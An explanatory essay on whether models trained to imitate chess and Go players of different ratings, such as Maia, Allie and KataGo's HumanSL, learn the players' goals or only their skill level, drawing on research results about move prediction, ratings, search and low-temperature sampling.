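# Does imitating players of varying skill recover their intentions or only their competence level?

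## What does it mean to recover a player's intention?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. Board games and video games are among the main settings for testing it, because online servers keep millions of games by players of every strength. Models trained on these records can now play much as people of a given level do, mistakes included. It is less clear whether the models have learned what those people were trying to do, how well they could do it, or only which moves they tend to make, and this difficulty arises even with a single move.

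Suppose a beginner playing White has a queen on h5 and a bishop on d3. Black has castled kingside, and the black king stands behind three pawns. White takes the pawn on h7 with the queen, giving check. If the bishop's diagonal were open, this would be checkmate, because the king could not take a protected queen. But White's own pawn on e4 blocks the bishop, so the king takes the queen.

Several explanations fit the same game record, which contains one position and one move. The beginner may have wanted to win, planned an attack on the king and overlooked the pawn. Or the beginner may have wanted to win but had no plan, and took a pawn because it was available. The player may also have meant another square and released the mouse in the wrong place, or may not have wanted to win at all. *What is a sandbagger*, a Chess.com help page, describes people who lose on purpose to lower their rating,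 some of whom give away the queen before resigning so that it looks like a blunder or a misclick.

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) wrote that a machine that assumed every chess move was perfectly rational might well conclude from a losing move that the player preferred to lose. Russell had noted in an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, that one of two chess players usually loses, "but not on purpose".

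### Policies, goals and planners

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to learn one: it trains a model to predict the action that a recorded person took in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as learning the mapping from states to actions "without explicitly modeling the reward function". The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes, for N recorded actions, as

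L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here π is the policy, sₖ is the k-th recorded situation and aₖ is what the person did in it. The formula averages, over all the records, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move the person played. Training makes this average as small as it can. The loss is 0.69 for a move given a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a move given one chance in a hundred. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) describes this as a classification loss, the kind used to train programs to label images, with actions in place of labels.

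If a thousand beginners reach the position above and 600 of them capture on h7, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that move a probability of 0.6. A model that put nearly all its probability on a better move would have a high loss on those 600 records. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents cloning as resting on the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally, but that assumption only affects whether the copy will be any good. Minimizing the loss works just as well on beginners' moves, and it produces a model that plays like a beginner.

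A player's final goal is the outcome the player wants, such as winning. A plan is an intermediate aim that serves this goal, such as attacking the king. Russell argues that limited computing power forces people to organise their behaviour in layers like this, committing to a high-level goal and then choosing among subtasks. The everyday word "intention" covers both goals and plans, but a program that treated the attack on the king as the final goal would keep attacking even when a quiet exchange of queens would win easily.

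A reward function states a goal formally by assigning a number to each outcome or action for how good it is. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The chapter warns against also rewarding plans for winning, such as capturing pieces, because a program might then find a way to capture pieces even if it lost the game.

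Reward functions can be very short. Russell points out that in backgammon the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, while the value of a position in the middle of the game depends in a very complex way on the dice rolls still to come. The goal of chess also fits on one line, and almost everything that separates a master from a beginner is knowledge of which moves serve that goal. A model that learns from moves therefore has far more to learn about how people play than about what they are playing for.

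A planner is the process, perfect or flawed, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Each reading of the lost queen then combines a reward function with a planner. One has a reward for winning and a planner that overlooks blocked diagonals, while the other has a reward for losing and a planner that works well. Both produce the same move, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot determine which pair is the true one.

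Some errors are idiosyncratic, meaning they differ from player to player, so they average out across many players. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, which many players make in the same situation. If 40 percent of beginners go wrong in some position but their choices are spread over twenty different bad moves, the good move is still by far the most common in the data. If 60 percent make the same blunder (a move that sharply lowers the player's chance of winning), such as capturing on h7, then the blunder is the most common move.

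Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, through biases such as loss aversion and limits such as forgetfulness and short planning horizons. Chess players also make systematic mistakes. The University of Toronto CSSLab reports that Maia, a chess model trained on human games, predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, even when the mistake is as serious as leaving a queen to be taken. Mistakes peculiar to one player can be predictable too. A player may fall for the same trick every week, and anyone who knows that player could predict it, even though the habit wouldn't show up in an average over thousands of players.

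### What a rating measures

Competence level is how well a player achieves the final goal, measured against other players. The usual estimate of it is a rating, a number calculated from wins and losses that predicts results between players. The best-known system is the one that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. In its common form, a player A with rating Ra who meets a player B with rating Rb has the expected score

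E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a 200-point lead the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. For an 800-point lead the exponent is −2 and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning. A player who wins 76 games in a hundred and loses the rest scores 0.76, and so does one who wins 52 and draws 48. Two people can share a rating and play quite unlike each other.

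The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a table instead of the formula, but the two nearly agree. In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) lists an expected score of 0.76 for leads of 198 to 206 points and rounds it to 1.0 for any lead above 735. After a game, FIDE subtracts the expected score from the actual one and multiplies the difference by a coefficient, which is 20 for most established adult players rated below 2400. A favourite with a 200-point lead gains 4.8 points by winning and drops 15.2 by losing.

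The rating calculation does not use the moves. A rating measures success at the goal set by the rules, so it cannot show whether a player had a different goal, such as losing on purpose. Outlook India's *Sandbagging In Chess Explained* (2025) reports that in August 2025 FIDE imposed a six-month ban on Li Haoyu, a former prodigy who had lost thirteen games in a row across two tournaments. The formula lowers a player's rating for deliberate losses exactly as it does for honest ones. A model that receives the label "1100" along with a player's moves therefore has a summary of the player's results. Inferring what the player wanted from that label requires assuming that the player was trying to win.

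### Three tests of recovery

Recovering a player's intention can mean three things, and a model may do one without the others.

The least demanding sense of recovering a player's intention is prediction, where the model assigns a probability to each move the player might make in a position. A common score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top move is the one the human played. A model can score well without containing anything that people would recognise as a goal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines the extreme case, a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Such a table would predict the person perfectly, but he considers it a wide open problem to work out from the table what the person wants.

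Correction means acting as the player would have acted with fewer errors. For the beginner with the queen on h5, that might mean pushing the e4 pawn one square first, which opens the bishop's diagonal and makes the threat of mate real. A strong engine might prefer a slow manoeuvre on the other side of the board. That may well be the better move, but it would be the engine's idea rather than a corrected version of the beginner's. Correction requires knowing the player's plan as well as their final goal, and being able to tell which parts of their behaviour were mistakes. Christiano treats identifying mistakes as the central problem. He argues that increasingly accurate models of a person lead only to mimicry, and that only a model of the person's mistakes specifies which behaviour to drop and which to keep.

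Transfer means stating the goal in a form that can guide action in new situations. If we shuffle the pieces at the start of the game or remove both queens, the beginners' records no longer cover the positions that arise, but "plus one for checkmate" still applies, and a competent planner can use it immediately. *Imitation Learning* notes that cloning suffers when the agent arrives in a state it has not seen. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to prefer learning a reward function from observed behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning, to imitating a policy: the reward function can transfer to new environments, the system may have to outperform humans, and people may need to understand the system.

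Passing the transfer test does not imply being able to predict a player's moves. Someone who has read the rules of chess can state the goal correctly without knowing where a particular beginner will put the queen.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only to predict moves. The cross-entropy loss depends on the move the person played, not on the move they would have played on a better day or on who won. A cloned policy might still correct errors or transfer to some degree as a by-product. Errors may average out over many players, or the network may come to represent the players' aims because doing so helps it predict their moves. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but high move-matching accuracy is not enough evidence for either.

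### Why games are a good test, and where they are a poor one

The rules of chess state what each player is trying to do, whereas in most human activity nobody can look up what a person wants. *The Nature and Objectives of the Game of Chess*, the first article of FIDE's laws, sets each player's objective as attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. If a method infers a goal from recorded moves, anyone can check it against this objective. Every finished game also has a score, and ratings estimate competence from separate evidence. Microsoft's *Project Maia* adds that chess is popular, has well-defined rules and remains unsolved, so there is plenty of data and plenty of room for error.

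But the researcher also knows that players want to win, and can build that goal into a method without noticing. A method that grades human moves with a chess engine and learns to prefer those with high grades gets its goal from the engine. It will play well, but this isn't evidence that it learned from the games that the players wanted to win.

The rulebook also fixes the objective of the game, which is not always the player's objective. In March 2021 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, opened an online tournament game against Hikaru Nakamura by moving his king on the second move. The grandmaster and columnist Luke McShane calls the idea "ostentatiously awful". Nakamura did the same, and the two moved their kings back and forth until the game was drawn by repetition after six moves. McGourty (2021) reported in *MCI 3* that Carlsen was free to have "a little bit of fun" because he topped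 the preliminary stage anyway. A cloning algorithm would treat the moves of that game as examples of how the strongest players in the world handle the opening.

Less famous players also have other aims. Someone trying an unfamiliar opening in a casual game may accept a loss for the sake of practice, and someone else may prefer a wild attack to a safe win. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) describes an experiment in which people played games that were new to them. An exploratory analysis found that participants asked for draws more often in games that were less fun and more evenly balanced, and generally surrendered more often in less enjoyable games. Players in that data may have resigned because they were losing or only because they were bored.

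When two players who both care about the result choose different moves, it can be hard to tell whether they differ in their goals or in what they expect from the opponent. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) discusses a position in which AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, forces an immediate draw with the move g4. A grandmaster remarked that practically nobody would play this, because other moves were equally free of risk and left the opponent chances to go wrong. The paper attributes the difference to motivation, since AlphaZero's training had no explicit term encouraging it to win, whereas humans play to get the most out of the position. But players with identical goals could also differ in this way if they had different expectations. All drawing moves are worth the same half point against an opponent who never errs, so g4 gives up winning chances only if the opponent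 might make a mistake.

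## How closely do chess and Go models match players of a given level?

Before 2020, chess programs that amateurs could beat were usually strong engines limited in how far ahead they searched. Such a program still aims to win but plans less well, so it might seem a fair model of a weaker player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with fifteen versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, each searching to a different depth. The test positions came from Lichess, a chess site that rates players with Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo. Each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900 had its own test set of about 500,000 positions. The sets excluded the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

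The weakened engines matched between 33 and 41 percent of the human moves, and every one of them matched strong players better than weak ones. The version that searched deepest agreed with 1900-rated players 5 percentage points more often than with 1100-rated players. At almost every rating, the strongest version of Stockfish predicted human moves best, even when it played far better than the humans did. An engine with shallow search is evidently weak in a different way from a beginner. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), written by the team behind the study, compares the weakened engines to ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

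Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, did somewhat better. It learns by playing against itself, so the researchers could use snapshots from different stages of its training as players of different strengths. The best snapshot matched 46 percent of human moves, but no snapshot matched players at one level much better than players at other levels. One matched about 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

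### Nine networks for nine levels

The same team then took the kind of network that AlphaZero uses and trained it to predict human moves instead of winning ones. The result, Maia, consisted of nine networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players in its band. Each network took in the position and each side's last six moves and, without searching ahead, gave a probability for every possible next move.

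McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that all nine networks predicted players' moves at these ratings more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela. Their accuracy ranged from 46 percent, when the 1900 network predicted 1100-rated players, to 52.9 percent. Each network was most accurate near the level it was trained on and less accurate for weaker and stronger players. The 1100 network did best on players in the 1200s, the 1500 network on players in the 1700s, and the 1900 network on players in the 1900s. Accuracy tended to peak slightly above the training level, perhaps because stronger players are easier to predict.

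These peaks rule out the theory that players at every level choose from the same good moves and weaker players just blunder at random more often. If that were true, as Maia Chess points out, no model could capture the style of 1100-rated players, because nobody can predict a random blunder. All nine networks would have learned to predict the same good moves, and all would have matched the strongest players best, as Stockfish did. The levels still have a great deal in common. Even the two Maia networks that disagreed most predicted the same move in 65 percent of positions.

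### One model for every rating

Separately trained networks can give an erratic picture of how people improve. For a single position, they might predict that players at one level find the right move, players at the next level make a serious mistake, and players at the level above that play well again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games, that uses skill conditioning, meaning it takes both players' ratings as inputs. It stores a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each rating band, and the vectors for the player and the opponent adjust how much weight the network gives to different features of the position.

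On the original Maia test positions, Maia-2 matched 53.3 percent of moves, averaged over three groups of players, and the best single Maia network matched 51.4 percent. Consistency improved more. Tang and colleagues checked in 100,000 positions whether the model's probability for the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale. It did in 27 percent of positions for Maia-2 and in about 1 percent for the original networks. One small dip is enough to fail this test, and networks trained separately will differ a little by chance, so some of the improvement must come from using one network. The researchers chose not to force the probability to rise, because real players may not improve steadily in every kind of position.

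Changing the player's rating while keeping the position fixed altered Maia-2's predicted move in at most 22 percent of positions, compared with at most 6 percent for the opponent's rating. Maia-2 therefore predicts the same move for a beginner as for an expert in nearly four out of five positions. A high overall score is weak evidence that a model has captured a particular level, because most of the moves that make up the score are the same across levels.

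*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that treats a chess game as a kind of text. Allie is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it predicts each move from all the moves before it. It learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Allie also predicts how long the player will think and who will win, and it treats resigning as a possible move.

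*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which is also a transformer but works on the 64 squares of the board instead of a list of moves. Monroe and colleagues compared it with the earlier models on the 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing.

| Model | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
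| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages Maia-2, which learned from slower games than the ones in the test. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI that wasn't designed to play chess, outscored both older Maia models when it received the game as text.

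In Maia-3 a rating enters as a blend of two learned vectors. One of them, e_weak, stands for a rating of 0, and the other, e_strong, stands for a rating of 5000, far beyond any human. For a player with rating k the model uses

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A rating of 1500 gives γ = 0.7, so the player's vector is 70 percent the weak vector and 30 percent the strong one. A rating of 2500 gives an even blend. The model computes a vector for each player and attaches both to every square of the board. Allie uses the same method with end points of 500 and 3000. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because few games exist at any exact rating. Blending gives players with similar ratings similar vectors, so the model can learn about 1500-rated players from games at 1490 or 1510.

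Training adjusts the two vectors along with the rest of the network until the predictions improve, without any description of what weakness consists of. But Monroe and colleagues note that entering the rating as a plain number would give the model just as much capacity. All players rated 1500 get the same blend of the two vectors, so any information that distinguishes them, including what they want, has to come from the moves.

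### Plans and past positions

Monroe and colleagues found that a small version of Maia-3 matched players' moves more often when it was given earlier positions as well as the current one. It matched 54.0 percent of moves with no earlier positions and 55.4 percent with the seven most recent. Going back 31 positions gave no further gain. Tang and colleagues had given Maia-2 the current position alone. They relied on the principle that the best move in chess depends only on where the pieces now stand, apart from a few rules such as those on castling and repetition, and they judged the effect of earlier moves on human choices to be "anecdotally small".

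Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier positions help because players form plans, reveal weaknesses and make choices that their earlier moves foreshadow. If someone has just moved a knight and a queen towards the enemy king, the next move probably continues the attack. This would suggest that the model picks up something about players' intentions, at least their plans if not their final goals.

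The details only partly fit this reading. Seven positions cover about three and a half moves by each side, which is enough for a short manoeuvre but not for a strategy that takes fifteen moves. The gain also shrank steadily as ratings rose, although one would expect strong players to plan more. Their plans may be easier to read from the current position alone. Monroe and colleagues offer a second explanation in their appendix, that history gives information about the player. Someone who ignored a threat on the last move may well ignore it again, and a model can learn that without representing any plan. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether Maia-3 predicts the later steps of a plan better than it predicts other moves by the same player.

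### Which mistakes are predictable

Maia predicts the exact move in about a quarter of serious blunders, which is well above chance. Chess positions offer twenty or more legal moves on average, so a random guess would be right about one time in twenty. Every model still predicts good moves more accurately than bad ones.

Maia Chess describes a position where White has a large advantage and can attack the black queen by pushing a pawn to b6. The push is tempting but wrong, because the queen then captures on c5 and White loses most of the advantage. The correct move is a pawn capture on a6, which opens lines on that side of the board. The Maia networks for ratings 1100 to 1400 predicted the push, which the player in the game chose, and the networks for 1500 to 1900 predicted the capture. The team picked this example for its clarity, but the pattern is fairly common. Tang and colleagues counted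 positions in which a model predicts an inferior move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. For Maia-2, about 22 percent of positions fit this pattern. Errors of this kind are systematic and disappear at a particular stage of learning.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, but not which move the player would make. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish's evaluation. Half of the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best network was right 67.7 percent of the time when given only the position, and 71.7 percent when also given the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's score for the position.

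Mistakes were easier to predict for groups of players than for individuals. McIlroy-Young and colleagues collected positions that had occurred more than ten times and had networks predict whether more than a tenth of the players who reached them had blundered. The best network was right 76.9 percent of the time. They suggest that grouping reduces noise, as one would expect if idiosyncratic errors average out and systematic ones remain. The group and individual scores aren't strictly comparable, because positions that recur come almost entirely from the opening and the endgame.

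Stockfish supplied the labels for both tasks, so the information about the goal of the game came from the engine. The specialised networks forecast blunders far better than the Maia move-predictors did. A network can accurately predict how often players will make a bad move without containing any usable signal that the move is bad.

### Rank and date in Go

Go players' kyu ranks count down to 1 as they improve, and dan ranks then count up from 1 to 9. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has had a companion network for imitating human play, HumanSL, since July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, HumanSL was trained to predict moves by players of all ranks and from different periods, and the user sets the rank and the date. *KataGo v1.15.x*, an announcement on the Online Go forum, adds that it can imitate professional play by year, back to 1800. Fashions change, especially in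 the opening, where many players took up ideas from AlphaZero, so two equally strong players from different decades can want the same result and still begin the game differently.

KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, show what an early version predicted players of three ranks would do in one position. For 20 kyu players, it predicted that Black would simply follow White's last move. For 1 dan players, it predicted moves that make good local shape, and for 9 dan players, a strike at a specific weak point, which analysis confirmed as one of the best moves on the board. The notes suggest that teaching tools could use such predictions to sort mistakes. If two errors are equally damaging, the more useful one to study is the one most players of that rank would have avoided. Unlike an engine's list of best moves, this would take the learner's level into account.

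The same kind of data can also answer the reverse question of how strong a player is, given their moves. Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a network to give every move a strength score. They divided 495,000 amateur games into eleven ranks, and at each training step they averaged the scores of seven moves from each rank. With rank 1 as the strongest and β_i as the average score for rank i, the model's probability that rank i comes out ahead of all the weaker ranks is

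P(i) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_{i+1}) + … + exp(β_n))

Training maximizes the product of these probabilities, which pushes the averages into the right order. To estimate an unknown rank, the system averages the scores over some games and picks the rank with the nearest average. It was right more than 80 percent of the time with 15 games, while a more conventional classifier reached only 49 percent with 100 games. A version trained on only the strongest and weakest ranks still passed 80 percent with 38 games. The moves therefore reflect something close to a single scale of strength, which a network can learn without knowing who won.

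These figures overstate how accurately the method ranks an individual, because the 15 games came from many people who shared a rank. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 15 games by one player. The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' estimator fell to 61 percent, though its estimate was within one rank of the correct one 97 percent of the time. Personal strengths and weaknesses cancel out in a mixed sample but not in one person's games. Pooling games from many players also brings the average close to the middle of the rank, where small errors don't change the estimated rank.

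Kuboki and colleagues extended the earlier estimator by adding the probabilities that imitation models of several levels assign to a player's moves. They used HumanSL at ten ranks for Go and the nine Maia networks for chess. In Go, this raised accuracy from 71 to 80 percent with 10 pooled games and from 84 to 92 percent with 20. With 15 games from a single player, accuracy rose only about two points, to 63.2 percent. Models of weak players helped distinguish between strong players. A 7 dan model assigns about the same probability to the moves of 8 dan and 9 dan players, but a 1 dan model assigns a clearly lower probability to the 9 dan player's moves.

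Kuboki and colleagues also gave their estimator the average loss from the player's moves, as judged by a strong program. With pooled Go games, this made almost no difference. The result suggests that a player's level shows at least as much in which moves they choose as in how much those moves lose. However, the other inputs may already have contained the same information, and the loss varied a great deal from game to game.

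Chen and colleagues also used their strength scores to choose moves. Their program searches ahead and gives less weight to moves whose strength score is far from that of the target rank. It matched 51.33 percent of human moves in Go, while the previous method for adjusting a program's strength matched 42.56 percent. Most of this gap arises because the older method picks somewhat at random among the moves it has searched. The same search with no adjustment for strength matched 50.35 percent, so adjusting for rank added only about one percentage point on average, and slightly more for the weakest players.

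### Adding search to a human policy

HumanSL and the Maia networks predict moves without working through what might happen next. The KataGo release notes compare this to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and warn that it will be less accurate for high dan players, who read sharply. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though search ought to help with players who calculate.

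Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got better results by keeping the search close to the human policy. The program plays out possible continuations in its memory. At each step it prefers moves that have led to good results so far, with a bonus for moves that the human policy considers likely. In effect it looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

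Σ Q(s, a) π(a | s) − λ D(τ ‖ π)

Q(s, a) is the estimated result of playing move a in position s, and τ is the policy learned from humans. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The program plays whatever move looks best for winning when λ is near zero, and approaches the human policy as λ grows.

With a suitable setting, search raised the accuracy of the 1900 Maia network on its own rating band from 53.2 to 54.3 percent, and that of a network for professional Go from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. When the pull towards the human policy was too weak, search lowered accuracy. Among the Maia networks, the benefit grew with rating, from 0.2 points for the 1100 network to 0.5 for the 1500 network and 1.1 for the 1900 network. It was larger still when a network predicted players above the level it had learned from. Jacob and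 colleagues infer that as people improve, their play changes in roughly the way a little search changes a model's.

The first term of the formula includes the goal of winning, because Q estimates who will win. The networks learned to make this estimate from recorded game results. A cloned policy with search therefore combines habits learned from moves with an objective that the researchers supplied. This combination predicts strong players better than the habits alone, which is some evidence that these players pursue that objective by calculating, but not that the clone had discovered it.

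Allie searches more in positions where it predicts that a human would think for longer. In 7,483 games against people on Lichess, its strength came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' on average. Its move-matching accuracy barely changed, as the table above shows, so search can evidently correct a model's overall strength without making it much better at predicting the next move.

The largest gains in accuracy are at the very top of the rating scale. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes a system that takes the sixteen moves Maia-3 considers most likely, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and uses a small extra network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. On blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. This group had only 105 players after Carlson removed bots and rule-breakers, whose accounts had made at least three quarters of the recorded moves at that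 level.

Carlson also trained two versions that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations lowered the cross-entropy loss by 2.3 percent for players rated in the 2800s, 5.1 percent in the 2900s and 9.6 percent above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's top-predicted move failed for a tactical reason and the human had avoided it. The same comparison in Go showed no gain for strong amateurs and a gain of about 2 percent for professionals. The gain was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it can't come from players memorising program moves alone.

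The rating at which calculation begins to matter is less clear. Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1 percent between 2500 and 2800, but this is weak evidence that search adds little there. Nearly all the games were blitz, and Carlson had Stockfish evaluate blitz positions only from 2800 upwards, so below that the system mostly had no search results to use. The smaller but steady gains that Jacob and colleagues found at 1500 and 1900 are better evidence for ordinary players.

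### What a matching score can show

A chess engine that plays to win matches a good share of human moves without having seen any human games. Tang and colleagues tested several versions of one such engine, Leela, on the same positions as Maia-2, which learned from human games. For players rated up to 1600, the best version of Leela matched 40.5 percent of moves and Maia-2 matched 51.7 percent. For players above 2000, the figures were 48.7 and 53.9 percent. Learning from human games thus added about 11 percentage points for the weaker group and 5 for the stronger one. Part of this gain comes from learning which of several equally good moves people prefer. But the gain is larger for weaker players, who make more errors, which suggests that much of it comes from learning the errors people make.

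To predict moves well, a model therefore has to capture a player's errors as much as their aims. A model that represented only a beginner's aim of winning would predict too many good moves, while one that represented only the beginner's habits would be a smaller version of Christiano's lookup table. Move-matching accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds of information, so a score of 57 percent could come from either or from any mixture.

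The highest achievable score is also unknown. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 beginners capture on h7, so a model that knows only the position and the rating can be right at most 60 percent of the time. The ceiling for a whole test set is the average share of players who choose the most common move in each position, but this can't be measured directly because most positions occur only once. Monroe and colleagues suspect that the ceiling is around 50 percent for low and middling players, because larger networks bring little improvement at those levels. For very strong players, Maia-3 improved on earlier models without search by up to 5 points, which suggests that there is more left to learn. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the ceiling keeps rising with skill or falls again above 2600.

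The maximum accuracy also depends on what information the model receives. Maia Chess reports that further training on one person's games raised accuracy to as much as 65 percent for some players. Carlson gave each player a learned vector, which lowered the loss most for the weakest players, by 1.4 percent for those rated 1000 to 1250 compared with 0.3 percent for those just below 2500. Some moves that look random across a rating band therefore reflect the habits of individual players. The 43 percent of moves that Maia-3 fails to predict must include some pure accidents, but they may also include moves that follow plans the model cannot infer from a rating and seven past positions.

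## Does a model trained on weak players play as weakly as they do?

A model such as Maia-3 gives a probability for every possible move. It can then either always play the most probable move or sample, playing a move with a probability of 0.3 three times in ten. This choice can change the strength of the same network by several hundred rating points, and a network that always plays its top move sometimes beats the people whose games it learned from.

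Such a network may play better than the players it was trained on because choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote, and a group of voters can be right more often than any of its members. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network has worked out what the players were trying to do and does it better than they could.

### How a vote removes some errors and entrenches others

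Programmers usually control the choice with a sampling temperature, T. If p(a) is the probability that the network has learned for move a, the program plays that move with probability

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the formula returns the learned probabilities. At T = 0.5 it squares each of them before rescaling, which shrinks small numbers more than large ones. As T approaches 0, the most probable move takes all the probability.

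Suppose that players at some level find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time, and that their other choices are split evenly among twelve inferior moves, at 5 percent each. Halving the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The squares are 0.16 for the best move and 0.0025 for each of the others, or 0.03 for all twelve, so the best move's probability rises to 0.16/0.19, or about 0.84. It more than doubles, even though most of the players chose an inferior move, because their errors were spread over many different moves.

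Suppose the position contains a trap, and 55 percent of players choose the losing move, 35 percent choose the best move, and 1 percent choose each of ten other moves. Squaring these shares gives 0.3025, 0.1225 and 0.0001. After rescaling, the losing move has a probability of about 0.71 and the best move about 0.29. At T = 0.1, the losing move's probability rises to about 0.99. In the earlier example of the capture on h7, a model that always plays its top move would lose the queen every time.

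The formula applies the same way to both positions because it has no term for how good a move is. Lowering the temperature improves play where players make different mistakes, but worsens it where the most popular move is a shared mistake. The effect on a whole game depends on how often each kind of position arises and how much the move matters there.

### When a copy can beat its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used that word for cases in which a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the people it learned from. (Allie is the work of a different Zhang.) In their mathematical setting, each of k players has their own probabilities f_i(a | x) for each move a in each position x, and a recorded move is equally likely to come from any of them. A network with unlimited data and perfect training then learns the average of the players:

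f̄(a | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(a | x)

Sampling from this average at T = 1 provably never beats the best player, because the network's expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three players find the best move 30, 40 and 50 percent of the time, the network finds it 40 percent of the time.

Low temperature can change this result. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at every temperature below some threshold outscores the best player if and only if always playing the top move does. Their proof divides each move's probability p by the temperature T and exponentiates the result, instead of raising p to a power, but both methods always choose the top move in the limit as T falls to zero.

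They also describe two idealised cases in which the best move is certain to be the most probable. In the first, a single player knows the best move but sometimes picks a legal move at random instead. If that happens 60 percent of the time and there are thirty legal moves, the best move has a probability of 0.42 and every other move 0.02. In the second, several players have each mastered one part of the game and play at random in the rest. With five such players and thirty legal moves, the best move has an average probability of about 0.23 and each alternative about 0.03, even though four of the five players are choosing at random.

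Both cases assume that a player who errs chooses at random, so no wrong move can collect many votes. This rules out traps, where many players make the same mistake. The more general theorem allows for traps but leaves open whether the top moves are good enough to beat the best player, which depends on what kinds of mistakes real players make.

### Three models with a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, called ChessFormers, with 50 million parameters each on Lichess games from 2023. They trained one only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and the third on games by players up to 1500. The models receive each game as a string of characters, with no board, rules or ratings. The string ends with the game's result, but during play a model has only the moves so far.

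Each ChessFormer played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on. The models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. A player rated 1500 has an expected score of about 0.95 against one rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 became much stronger than the players it was trained on.

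The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Zhang and colleagues first rated Stockfish itself by having it play several hundred games against the Maia bots on Lichess, which put its level 1 at 1552, give or take 45 points. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of about 1468 from Stockfish's developers, on a different scale, and warn that ratings from different chess-model papers are not comparable. An error of 100 points would hardly matter to a gain of nearly 500, but it would be about half the gain of roughly 200 for the model capped at 1300.

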